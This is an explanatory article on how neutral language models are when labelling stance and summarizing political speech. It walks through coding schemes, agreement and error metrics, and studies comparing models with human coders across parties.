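# Neutrality of language models used to classify and summarize political speech

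## How language models label and summarize what politicians say

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label or summarize a political speech within seconds. Political scientists use them to classify statements by topic, by the side the speaker takes or by ideology. Public bodies, newsrooms and voters use them to condense what politicians and parties say. Most people would want a model to do this work neutrally, but a model can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Neutrality can mean that the model's labels match those of careful human readers, that its mistakes fall evenly on all parties, that the name of the speaker's party doesn't affect the model's output, or that a summary leaves nobody out.

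Social scientists were labelling political speech long before language models existed, using a method called content analysis. They write a codebook, a set of rules for which label each statement gets, and train people, known as coders, to apply it. They then count the labels and use the counts as evidence for claims about parties, for example that the Social Democrats grew friendlier to immigration between two elections.

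The best-known collection of this kind in political science is the Manifesto Project. The *Manifesto Project Dataset* (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries, starting in 1945. Coders split each election programme into short statements and assign each statement to one category. Many categories come in pairs. In *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (Manifesto Research Group, 2025), for example, code 101 is for favourable mentions of a country with which the party's own country has a special relationship, and code 102 is for unfavourable ones. The other long-running effort, the Comparative Agendas Project, records which issues politicians pay attention to, but not which side they take. *CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 major topics and 220 subtopics. Immigration, refugees and citizenship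 share code 900, so a speech for open borders gets the same code as a speech for closed ones.

All this takes a lot of labour. In the Manifesto Project's early years, the members of the research group collected the data themselves and settled doubtful cases by discussion. After 1989, according to Volkens (2002), in *Manifesto coding instructions*, the project hired coders and trained them with a handbook and a reliability test. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, estimate that the two projects together took decades, millions of dollars and hundreds of trained annotators. The Manifesto Project alone covers over three million sentences, and repeating the work as a check would be too expensive. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding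 of party manifestos*, point out that nearly every manifesto was coded by only one person. In their own experiment, trained coders misclassified text seriously enough that they recommended a much simpler scheme.

Computers made labelling cheaper well before LLMs, mostly by counting words. Benoit and colleagues show the weakness of that approach with two pro-worker sentences: Marx's line in *Das Kapital* about capital living, vampire-like, on the labour it sucks, and a 2019 promise by Britain's Liberal Democrats to set up an independent review of the living wage. Any reader notices how far apart they are, but the difference is hard to detect by counting words. An LLM takes instructions in ordinary language, so a researcher can paste the codebook into the prompt and get a label at once, without first hand-labelling thousands of examples to train a program. Political scientists adopted LLMs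 quickly, and McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Magic Words or Methodical Work* that adoption outpaced the development of ways to check the results.

### One sentence, from manifesto to table

In an experiment on party labels, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017, *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*) gave ten human coders 200 statements, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," from an Austrian election manifesto. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025, *LLMs as annotators*) later gave the same statements and instructions to four models from OpenAI and Meta.

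Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the model each statement and asked whether its stance on immigration and multiculturalism was positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. Under the prompt's definitions, positive statements include approval of immigration, acceptance of refugees, appreciation of other cultures and demands to open the labour market to foreign workers. Negative statements include demands for less immigration, scepticism towards other cultures and religions, preferential treatment of Austrians in the labour market and restrictive asylum laws. They ran the prompt ten times for each statement and used the most frequent label for the comparison with the human coders.

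On a strict reading of the definitions, the label should be "neutral or unclear", because the sentence praises the policy as "modern" and "objective" but doesn't specify how many people it would let in. Still, one coder may read "objective" as a rebuke to parties that campaign against foreigners and choose "positive", while another may read it as a plan to select immigrants by economic need and choose "negative". The German original, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer print in their appendix, begins "Wir Grüne" ("We Greens"). That would be enough for many readers to choose a label, but whether coders should use such knowledge is itself disputed.

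Models and people disagreed on other statements from the same set. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report the labels below for versions without a party name.

| Statement (shortened) | Models | Human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage people with a migration background to train as teachers | positive | positive |
| Only a clearly regulated asylum procedure can prevent illegal migration | negative | negative |
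| Assess every year how many immigrants are needed, and with what qualifications | neutral | negative |
| Expand the fast-track asylum procedure | negative | neutral |
| Welcome motivated people who contribute skills and appreciate Austrian culture | positive | neutral |

Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that coders familiar with Austrian politics recognized the yearly needs assessment as a theme of anti-immigration campaigns, in which deciding how many immigrants may come, and of what type, has been a standing issue. The words alone don't show this connection. A different codebook would also have produced a different label. In the migration codebook of MARDY, a German research project on political debates, "controlled migration" is a separate claim, for rules that need not aim to reduce numbers, such as a plan to manage immigration according to labour needs, language skills and training.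 A coder using that codebook would label the needs assessment as support for controlled migration, without having to decide whether it is hostile. A label can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a codebook, and much of what looks like bias in a model may be the result of a vague coding rule.

The labels given to vague statements matter because they are used to calculate a party's score. Suppose a manifesto has 50 statements on immigration, of which 20 are positive, 15 negative and 15 neutral. A simple score subtracts the negative share from the positive share, which gives 40% minus 30%, or +10 points. If ten of the neutral statements are of the "modern and objective" sort and a model labels them positive, the score rises to +30 points. The party then appears more favorable to immigration, even though its manifesto is the same.

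### Topic, stance and four other tasks

Researchers ask models to identify a statement's topic and tone as well as its stance, which is the position it takes towards a target. The topic of the Austrian sentence is easy to label as immigration (code 900). Tone is the warmth or hostility of the language, and it can differ from stance. For example, "Their cruel border policy shuts out people we need" is hostile in tone but favourable to immigration. If a prompt asks only whether a statement is "negative", the model may confuse tone with stance.

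An ideological position is a place on a scale, such as left to right, and usually describes a whole document or party. Benoit and colleagues have models estimate it in two steps. A model first summarizes a manifesto's content on one issue in 300 to 400 words of English. It then scores the summary on a seven-point scale that has a written description for each point. Across 235 manifestos in 21 languages, the average of the models' scores correlated highly with the ratings of country specialists. The summary lets a researcher who cannot read Hungarian or Finnish see what a score is based on, but anything the summary omits or tones down will be missing from the score.

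Truth rating means judging whether a factual claim is correct. A coder can judge stance from the text and the codebook, but rating truth requires outside evidence, and many political statements, including the Austrian one, contain no factual claim to check. Summarizing has no fixed list of labels, so counting right and wrong labels won't catch errors such as leaving out a speaker, inventing or misattributing a claim, or making a demand sound milder or harsher than it was.

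### A dataset or an answer

The same model can serve as a research instrument or as a source of information for voters, and errors cause different harm in each role. Researchers analyze the labels in aggregate and rarely look at a single one. Random mistakes blur the differences between parties, and mistakes that consistently lean one way shift a party's measured position. But researchers can check a sample by hand before publishing, and other scholars can repeat the coding.

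A voter who asks a chatbot what the Greens want on immigration sees one answer and generally has no manifesto at hand to compare it with. If the answer turns "a modern and objective immigration policy" into "more immigration", the voter is left with a false belief about the party, and the party has reason to complain. Correct answers to other people do not fix that error. Individual errors also matter when newsrooms and public bodies summarize debates, but there one mistake reaches every reader at once.

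### Measuring errors and agreement

In a hypothetical batch of 100 statements, 40 are anti-immigration according to the reference labels, which usually come from human coders and are treated as correct for the test. A model labels 36 statements anti-immigration, and 30 of those labels are correct. A table called a confusion matrix shows the four possible outcomes.

| | Model: anti-immigration | Model: other | Total |
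|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: anti-immigration** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Reference: other** | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The six statements that wrongly received the label are false positives, and the ten that should have received it but did not are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of "other" statements that the model mislabelled, 6 out of 60, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of anti-immigration statements that it missed, 10 out of 40, or 25%.

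Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, here 30 out of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of true cases that the model found, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.79. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is, so it penalizes a model that raises its recall by overusing a label. A model that called all 100 statements anti-immigration would have perfect recall and 40% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 0.70 but an F1 of 0.57. With three labels instead of two, the matrix has nine cells, and researchers commonly calculate F1 for each label and average the results.

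The matrix also shows why it matters how the labels are used. The model made 16 mistakes, but its total of 36 is only four short of the true 40 because false positives and false negatives partly cancel. That may be accurate enough for a researcher who needs only the total, but a reader who relies on single labels is misinformed 16 times in 100.

All these figures presuppose that one side is correct. Krippendorff's alpha does not. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a measure of agreement among coders, judges or measuring instruments of any kind, so a model can simply take its place as one more coder. The formula is

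α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. In the example the model and the reference differ on 16 of 100 statements, so Dₒ is 0.16. To find Dₑ, pool all 200 labels, 76 of them "anti-immigration" and 124 "other". Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with a probability of 2 × 76 × 124 / (200 × 199), or about 0.47. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.47, roughly 0.66. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

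The correction for chance matters most when a label is rare. If only 5 of 100 statements are anti-immigration, a model that never uses the label misses all five and still agrees with the reference 95% of the time, but its alpha is slightly below zero. Researchers can also set alpha to count a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" as worse than one between "positive" and "neutral". On the Austrian statements, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that average alpha with human coders ranged from 0.43 for the weakest model to 0.56 for the strongest, which is too low to treat the models as interchangeable with the coders.

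### Opinion slant and coding error

None of these numbers measures a model's opinions. Opinion slant is the political leaning of the views a model gives when asked, and researchers look for it in the model's own answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a five-point scale that places an answer between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite several studies in which models leaned left of centre. Coding error is a mismatch between a model's label and the reference label, and it can occur without any political leaning. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three open models labelled tweets about abortion. The reference labels put the share of "against" tweets at 67.5%, while the models put it at between 27.9% and 43.9%. The models' labels shifted towards "none", the non-committal option, so the low share of "against" labels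 is not the sign of a pro-choice slant it may appear to be. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examines models that predict votes in the European Parliament from speeches, and their accuracy dropped most for right-wing and far-right groups. The models treated phrases such as "national sovereignty" as signs of a vote against and words such as "climate" as signs of a vote in favour, even where the speaker was arguing the opposite. This diagnosis relies on the models' explanations of their own predictions, which may not reflect how they made them, but crude keyword matching would be enough to produce lopsided errors in a model with no political leaning.

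## Agreement with human coders and what it proves

Researchers who use a model as a coder usually justify it by showing that its labels match people's. They can't demand a perfect match, because people don't match each other perfectly either. Benoit and colleagues point out that in the experiment by Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, coders applying the Manifesto Project's scheme typically reached a reliability of only 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers therefore usually claim that a model is good enough if it agrees with human coders about as well as they agree with one another.

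The claim rests on a measurement of how often the labels match and on a less certain inference that matching labels are correct. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), when a model and a coder disagree, the model may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both labels. A model and a coder can also agree because they made the same mistake.

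### A test with a known answer

In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) avoided the problem by asking which party a tweet's author belongs to, a question whose answer doesn't depend on any coder. The US sample was 250 tweets by Democratic politicians and 250 by Republicans, all from the two months before an election. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, guessed the party from the text. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field did the same, as did ten crowd workers per tweet, who were recruited online and screened with control questions.

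GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. The experts averaged 83%, and their majority vote reached 86%. The crowd workers' most common answer was right 85.4% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate in the other ten countries, but in every country it outscored two conventional programs that Törnberg had trained on thousands of labelled tweets.

If Törnberg had used the experts' majority vote as reference labels instead of the known correct ones, a flawless model would have scored only 86%, because the vote was wrong on 70 of the 500 tweets. GPT-4 made 33 errors, an accuracy of 93.4%, but it would have scored between 79.4% and 92.6%, depending on how many of its errors matched the vote's.

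Most studies have no independent way to establish the correct labels. In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) compared GPT-4 with expert coders on four variables in tweets and news articles. When the experts' labels are the standard in such a comparison, a model can at best match the experts.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably do better on Törnberg's test. But guessing an author's party is a different task from labelling what the author says. One tweet praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month and the role people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly guessed a Republican and, when Törnberg asked why, linked the subject to opposition to abortion. The guess was impressive,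 but using the same link to label the tweet's stance on abortion would be a mistake, since the tweet doesn't mention abortion. A high score on this test shows that a model can match themes to parties, but a stance coder may need to ignore those associations.

### Averages over whole manifestos

Models get their best results when estimating party positions. Benoit and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write summaries and then score all three models' summaries, giving nine scores per issue. They ran the procedure twice, with and without scored examples in the prompt, and averaged all 18 scores.

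Benoit and colleagues compared the models' average scores with expert surveys, in which a dozen or more country specialists typically place each party on the same issue. On most of the six issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. To find out how high the correlation could reasonably be, they split a pool of experts in two at random, correlated the averages of the two halves, and repeated this a thousand times. The halves typically correlated at around 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as closely as one panel of experts would agree with another. Scores calculated from the Manifesto Project's hand-coded labels correlated less well with the experts on every issue.

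Three months later, Benoit and colleagues ran everything again with the latest versions of the same models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.96 to 0.98 on four issues and at 0.92 on the environment. The method is therefore reproducible, but its scores could still be biased, because a consistent bias would appear in both runs.

The sixth issue, decentralization, scored only 0.69 in the rerun, and the models also agreed much less with the experts on it. The experts had placed parties across the whole range from centralizing to decentralizing, but nearly all the manifestos favoured some decentralization. The Manifesto Project's human coders, who also worked from the text, had found hardly any statements against it. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the experts were drawing on knowledge that parties leave out of their manifestos. If so, neither the models nor the experts were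 wrong, because the models measured what parties publish while the experts measured what parties want. A researcher has to decide which of these the study is about before treating either measure as the reference.

Benoit and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't treat anyone's labels as the truth. Most theories of coalition government predict that a coalition's agreed policy will lie between the positions of its member parties. Across 23 coalition agreements, the models' estimates fit this prediction significantly more often than estimates from hand-coded labels did, again except on decentralization.

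### Single labels in published studies

Agreement looks much worse when researchers compare labels one at a time. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) used 15 models to relabel the data from 14 published political science studies, producing more than 300 million labels. *LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a reader's summary of their paper, reports an alpha between the models and the original labels of 0.12 to 0.41, against a recommended minimum of 0.8. Models agreed with one another only somewhat better, and replacing the original labels with a model's changed a study's conclusion 37% of the time. Yang (2025) writes in an online thread about the findings that putting a few labelled examples in the prompt barely helped.

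These figures don't show how well another group of people would have matched the original labels, some of which came from older computer programs. Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same test. They also took 14 published studies, drew 100 texts from each, and wrote a codebook for one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text is about taxes. Thirteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the codebooks. So did the three researchers, doctoral students at Harvard, who worked separately and didn't discuss difficult cases.

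In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Agreement was lower in the other seven studies, where the coders averaged 0.28 with each other and the same twelve models reached between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The models also agreed with the three coders more closely than 165 crowd workers did.

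People and models tended to have trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time when the other two gave the same label, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists with doctorates in the subject. Even they agreed with one another only 60% of the time on the texts where the models agreed least, compared with 93% on the texts where the models agreed most.

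This is good evidence that recent models can match careful readers who work from the same page of instructions. It is weaker evidence that they can match trained coding teams, because Nakamura and colleagues skipped the training, trial coding and discussion that textbooks recommend. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more than they did.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

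A correlation of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.3 can both be accurate descriptions of what models do, partly because averaging hides a lot of mistakes. Suppose parties' true positions vary with a variance of 1, and each score adds an error that also has a variance of 1. If *n* scores are averaged, and a share *s* of the error variance is common to all of them, the average correlates with the truth at

r = 1 / √(1 + s + (1 − s)/n)

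A single score correlates at 0.71, and the average of 18 scores with unrelated errors correlates at 0.97. If half the error variance is common to all the scores, the average of 18 correlates at only 0.81, and adding more scores hardly helps. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. It doesn't help a researcher who needs each individual label to be right.

Correlation is also a weaker test of agreement than alpha, which drops when one coder's scores are all shifted in the same direction. If a model placed every party one point too far to the left on a seven-point scale, its correlation with the experts wouldn't change, although every score would be wrong. Benoit and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of the scores, and found that models and experts matched closely on the economy, social policy, immigration and the European Union.

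Some concepts are simply easier to recognize than others. These are some of the results for the three human coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study:

| What the coders looked for | Alpha | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

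The coders agreed more often on commercial issues than on moral rhetoric, but alpha was lower for commercial issues because few texts dealt with those issues and alpha corrects for chance agreement. Their agreement on emotive rhetoric was no better than chance, so no model could agree well with all three coders, and a perfect match with one of them would prove very little about the model's accuracy.

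Low agreement is partly due to vague instructions. When coders judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their alpha was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and advice on mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose to 0.64, and several models came close to that. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them. When agreement is low, it makes sense to check the codebook before blaming the model.

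### Coders have politics too

If coders' politics affects how they read political statements, their labels are a poor standard of neutrality. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with a population-based sample in the Netherlands, then repeated it in the United States. Participants judged what position a party was taking in a statement. Some statements made the position explicit, while others were "underspecified", meaning the words alone didn't settle it. The researchers also varied whether participants could see who was speaking.

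The study found that both ideology and political knowledge can interfere with people's judgment of a stance. When a statement was underspecified, people who knew more about politics were more likely to see a position where the text gave none. The disagreements also differed between the two countries, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold in the other.

Under a strict linguistic rule, an underspecified statement contains no stance, so the well-informed participants were making mistakes. But newspaper readers fill in gaps all the time, and a researcher who wants to know how the public understands a statement may want coders to do the same. Benoit and colleagues found that models also differ in how they handle gaps. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to infer a position from the party's general outlook, while Claude's and Gemini's were more likely to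 say only that the manifesto didn't mention it.

Coders can also agree because they are alike. Van der Velden and colleagues note that researchers tend to rely on students or crowd workers, and that crowd workers are younger and more liberal than the general public. Such a group may agree on a label that much of the electorate would reject. Coders may disagree because one of them misread the text, because their politics influenced their labels, or because the text supports two readings, and alpha can't be used to tell these causes apart.

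Many projects settle disagreements between coders by majority vote and keep only the winning label, which erases the evidence of a partisan split. Suppose ten coders read "We will restore order at the border". Seven are left-leaning and label it anti-immigration, and three are right-leaning and label it neutral. The dataset records "anti-immigration". With seven right-leaning coders and three left-leaning ones, it would have recorded "neutral" under the same codebook. A 7–3 split can also come from carelessness, but nobody can tell from the winning label alone whether coders disagreed for political reasons or made mistakes.

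Hiring more coders from the same pool makes this worse. If 60% of the pool leans left and everyone reads the sentence according to their politics, the left-leaning reading gets a majority in 65% of panels of three coders, 85% of panels of 25 and 98% of panels of 101. The label becomes more reliable, meaning a new panel is more likely to reproduce it, but only because larger panels more consistently reflect the politics of the pool.

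When labels are set by majority vote, a model's score rises when it agrees with most coders and falls when it agrees with the minority. Van der Velden and colleagues recommend asking annotators about their characteristics and including their disagreement in the analysis instead of resolving it by vote. Researchers could then also calculate the model's agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning coders separately. A model that scores 0.8 with one group and 0.5 with the other is not neutral between them, even if its overall score looks acceptable.

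### Which way the errors point

Even if everyone accepts the reference labels, agreement with them measures how many errors a model makes, not which way those errors lean. Suppose a manifesto has 100 statements on immigration, of which 40 are positive, 40 negative and 20 neutral, so the party's score is 0. Three models each mislabel ten statements.

| | The ten errors | Alpha with the reference | Party's score |
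|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 negative statements labelled positive | 0.84 | +20 |
| Model B | 10 positive statements labelled negative | 0.84 | −20 |
| Model C | 5 errors in each direction | 0.84 | 0 |

All three models clear the recommended minimum of 0.8, and a researcher choosing among them on agreement alone would have no reason to prefer Model C.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that a more accurate coder can distort a result more than a less accurate one. The paper simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of its statistical model. One coder mislabelled records at random and was right 85% of the time, which gave an estimated effect of 0.62. A second was right 93.6% of the time but mostly missed side effects among patients who had taken the drug, and the estimate fell to 0.37. A third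 was right 93.8% of the time but mostly missed them among the other patients, and the estimate rose to 1.43. In a study of political speech, errors that fall more heavily on one party would distort a comparison between parties in the same way.

Yang and Wang found something similar in real data. They had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme and compared the scores with the original human grades. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders', at 0.73, produced only a modest estimate of the programme's effect. The model that came closest to the original estimate had a correlation of 0.65. They also reanalyzed a study of Russian state television, which had found that broadcasts were more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed the result.

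A model's lean is hardest to detect on ambiguous statements. Suppose human coders split evenly between "positive" and "neutral" on sentences like the Austrian Greens' promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy". Two coders picked at random will agree on such a sentence half the time. A model that always answers "positive" will also agree with a random coder half the time, as will one that always answers "neutral". Both models pass the usual test because they agree with people as often as people agree with each other. But if 20 of a manifesto's 100 statements are of this kind, the first model will score the party ten points higher than the average coder would, and the second will score it ten points lower.

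## Errors that fall more heavily on one party

A comparison between parties can survive a good deal of labelling error if the error is the same on both sides, but often it isn't. A model has unequal error if it finds a larger share of one party's hostile statements than of another's, or if it wrongly labels one party's harmless statements more often. Both rates affect the share of statements that the model reports as hostile:

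measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

A model's count of hostile statements includes the hostile statements it finds and the harmless ones it mislabels as hostile. Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 statements, and 20% of each party's statements are hostile. The model's recall is 90% for both parties, but its false positive rate is 5% for A and 15% for B.

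| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile statements | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile statements the model finds | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless statements it labels hostile | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Measured share | 22% | 30% |

The parties are equally hostile, but a researcher using this model would report that B is eight points more hostile than A. The model's overall accuracy is 90%, which would satisfy most researchers. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the false finding is also statistically significant. Collecting more speeches would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

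Unequal error can also hide a real difference. If only 10% of B's statements were hostile, half of A's rate, the same model would label 22.5% of B's statements and 22% of A's as hostile, and the two parties would look about equally hostile.

The effect of each kind of error depends on how common the label is. The ten-point difference in false positive rates moves B's share by eight points because it applies to the 80% of statements that are harmless. A ten-point difference in recall would have moved it by only two points. When a label is rare, false positives are therefore the main concern.

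False positives can become lopsided through a model's associations with a topic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, collected short online comments that people had judged harmless but models had flagged as toxic. They asked each model who had probably written the comment and in what situation. All three models introduced party politics that was absent from the comments, and Republicans more strongly than Democrats. The effect was strongest in GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced of the three, even though it flagged fewer harmless comments than the others.

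### Equal error rates are not enough

Requiring a model to have the same recall and the same false positive rate for every party does not ensure that it measures the difference between parties correctly. Suppose that 10% of party A's statements and 30% of party B's are hostile, and that the model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for both. It will label 18% of A's statements and 34% of B's as hostile. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and B's rate of hostile statements appears to be less than twice A's when it is actually three times as high.

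When the model's error rates are the same for both parties, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The parties stay in the right order as long as recall is higher than the false positive rate, but the measured gap is too small unless the model is perfect.

The hostile label is also less reliable for A than for B. The model labels 180 of A's statements hostile, and 90 of them are, a precision of 50%. For B, 270 of 340 labels are correct, or 79%. A journalist who cites one of A's flagged statements as an example of hostile rhetoric will be wrong half the time, compared with about one time in five for B. Party A could fairly complain, although the model mislabels harmless statements at the same rate for both parties.

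Now suppose another model gets both totals right, with recall still at 90%. It misses 10 of A's hostile statements and 30 of B's, so for the totals to be correct, it must wrongly label 10 of A's harmless statements and 30 of B's as hostile.

| | Equal error rates | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 10% and 10% | 1.1% and 4.3% |
| Measured share, A and B | 18% and 34% | 10% and 30% |
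| Precision, A and B | 50% and 79% | 90% and 90% |

The second model measures the gap exactly, and its labels are equally reliable for both parties. But a harmless statement is almost four times as likely to be labelled hostile if it comes from B, so this time B has reason to complain.

Better tuning won't remove the conflict. When the true shares differ, a model with equal error rates for both parties reports both shares correctly only if it makes no mistakes. Its precision is the same for both parties only if it has no false positives. Anyone who calls a model fair to all parties therefore has to say which quantity is equal. A researcher comparing parties mainly needs correct totals, while a politician whose harmless remark was flagged cares about the false positive rate.

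*Two Wrongs, No Right* provides measured error rates for the formula. In the study, three small open models labeled 500 tweets, 43% of which were hate speech according to the reference labels.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68.4% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 94.9% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 93.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and flagged almost a quarter of the others, but these errors happened to cancel out, so its total for the whole collection was exactly right. The study didn't sort the tweets by party, so it can't show unequal error directly. But if Zephyr had the same error rates on two parties whose true shares of hate speech were 20% and 60%, its labels would put those shares at 33% and 51%, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to 18.

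The models also erred in opposite directions. On a separate task, labelling offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, while Mistral missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. If researchers change models partway through a project, and so code one party's speeches with a model like Zephyr and the other party's with a model like Mistral, they will find a difference between the parties even if neither model has a political leaning.

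### Party groups in the European Parliament

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on speeches from across the political spectrum. They matched about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament with the speakers' recorded votes. Five models read the topic and the speech, answered as if they were the member speaking, and predicted a vote for or against. The test set had 1,548 speeches, half from members who voted for the motion and half from members who voted against it. These are the percentages of correct predictions when the prompt didn't mention the speaker's group:

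| Group | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.5 | Mistral Large | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 75 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 47 |
| Greens | 66 | 65 | 62 | 65 | 61 |
| Social Democrats | 88 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 89 |
| Renew (liberal) | 88 | 81 | 86 | 83 | 86 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 83 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 81 |
| ECR (right) | 84 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 54 |
| ID (far right) | 86 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 60 |

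Every model in this benchmark was least accurate on a left-wing group, which was the Left for Llama and the Greens for the other four. GPT-4o predicted the votes of far-right members correctly 86% of the time, against 66% for the Greens. Only Llama, a small model, was also far less accurate on both right-wing groups (ECR and ID) than on the centre. *ParlAI Vote*, a website built on the benchmark, comes with an error analysis that contradicts these figures by describing ECR and ID as the groups with the largest drops in accuracy.

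The error analysis is still useful for the kinds of mistake it identifies. The models most often erred by matching keywords, but they also tended to read criticism as a wish for reform. According to *ParlAI Vote*, centrist and left-wing groups often criticize a proposal to improve it, whereas right-wing groups may use similar words to reject it. When a member of ECR or ID called a proposal bureaucratic, the models predicted a vote in favour. They also tended to answer "for" when they were unsure.

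Yang and colleagues also found the reverse mistake in GPT-4o's predictions. One speaker called a policy's implementation "disappointing and slow" but urged colleagues to move forward together. GPT-4o predicted a vote against, but the speaker had voted in favor. Criticism can lead to errors in either direction, depending on how a party usually expresses support and opposition.

Yang and colleagues found evidence for the default to "for" that doesn't depend on the models' explanations of themselves. When they removed the speeches and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o and Llama predicted "for" almost every time. This would be a sensible guess in the Parliament itself, since 88% of the votes in the benchmark's training data are in favour. In a test set with equal numbers of votes for and against, it lowers accuracy, most of all for groups that often vote against.

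Differences in accuracy between groups are hard to interpret when the groups vote in favour at different rates. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of votes in favour and 70% of votes against, whichever group the speaker belongs to. Its accuracy will be 92.5% for a group that votes in favour 90% of the time and 77.5% for a group that does so 30% of the time. The accuracy figures differ by 15 points even though the error rates for each type of vote are the same in both groups. A researcher would have to calculate the error rates for votes in favour and votes against separately for each group to show that the model makes more errors on one group than the other for the same type of vote.

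Predicting a vote is also a different task from labelling a speech. A Green member might attack a climate bill as far too weak and then vote for it because nothing better is on offer. A model could correctly read that speech as critical and still wrongly predict a vote against the bill. Members of the same group vote alike about 95% of the time. On the test set, guessing each member's vote from how the rest of the group voted on the same motion was right 88% of the time, more often than any model that read the speech. Naming the group in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy for ECR members from 76% to 87%. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models mispredict some groups' votes, but only weak evidence that they misread those groups' speeches.

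Direct comparisons of coding errors by party are harder to find, partly because they need many hand-labelled statements from every party. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) makes such a comparison, but its human-labelled sample contains only three anti-solidarity statements by Greens, too few to estimate recall meaningfully.

Translation is another possible source of unequal error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84% on the original speeches to between 76% and 78% on machine translations. Researchers who translate only some parties' speeches could therefore create a difference in error rates between parties.

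### Left-wing and right-wing stances

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) had eight models, including GPT-3.5, label the stance of about 4,100 statements under four different prompts. The statements came from three American datasets, one of news articles and two of tweets. Ng and colleagues sorted them by political side, counting support for Donald Trump as right-leaning, for example, and support for Hillary Clinton as left-leaning. They then compared the models' F1 scores for the two groups.

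The scores differed significantly in all three datasets, but which side the models labelled better changed from one dataset to another. If the models had a consistent preference for one side, the same side should have scored better in all three. There was no significant difference between the models or between the prompts. The difference in scores remained even when a prompt asked the model to work out the statement's political bias before deciding on its stance.

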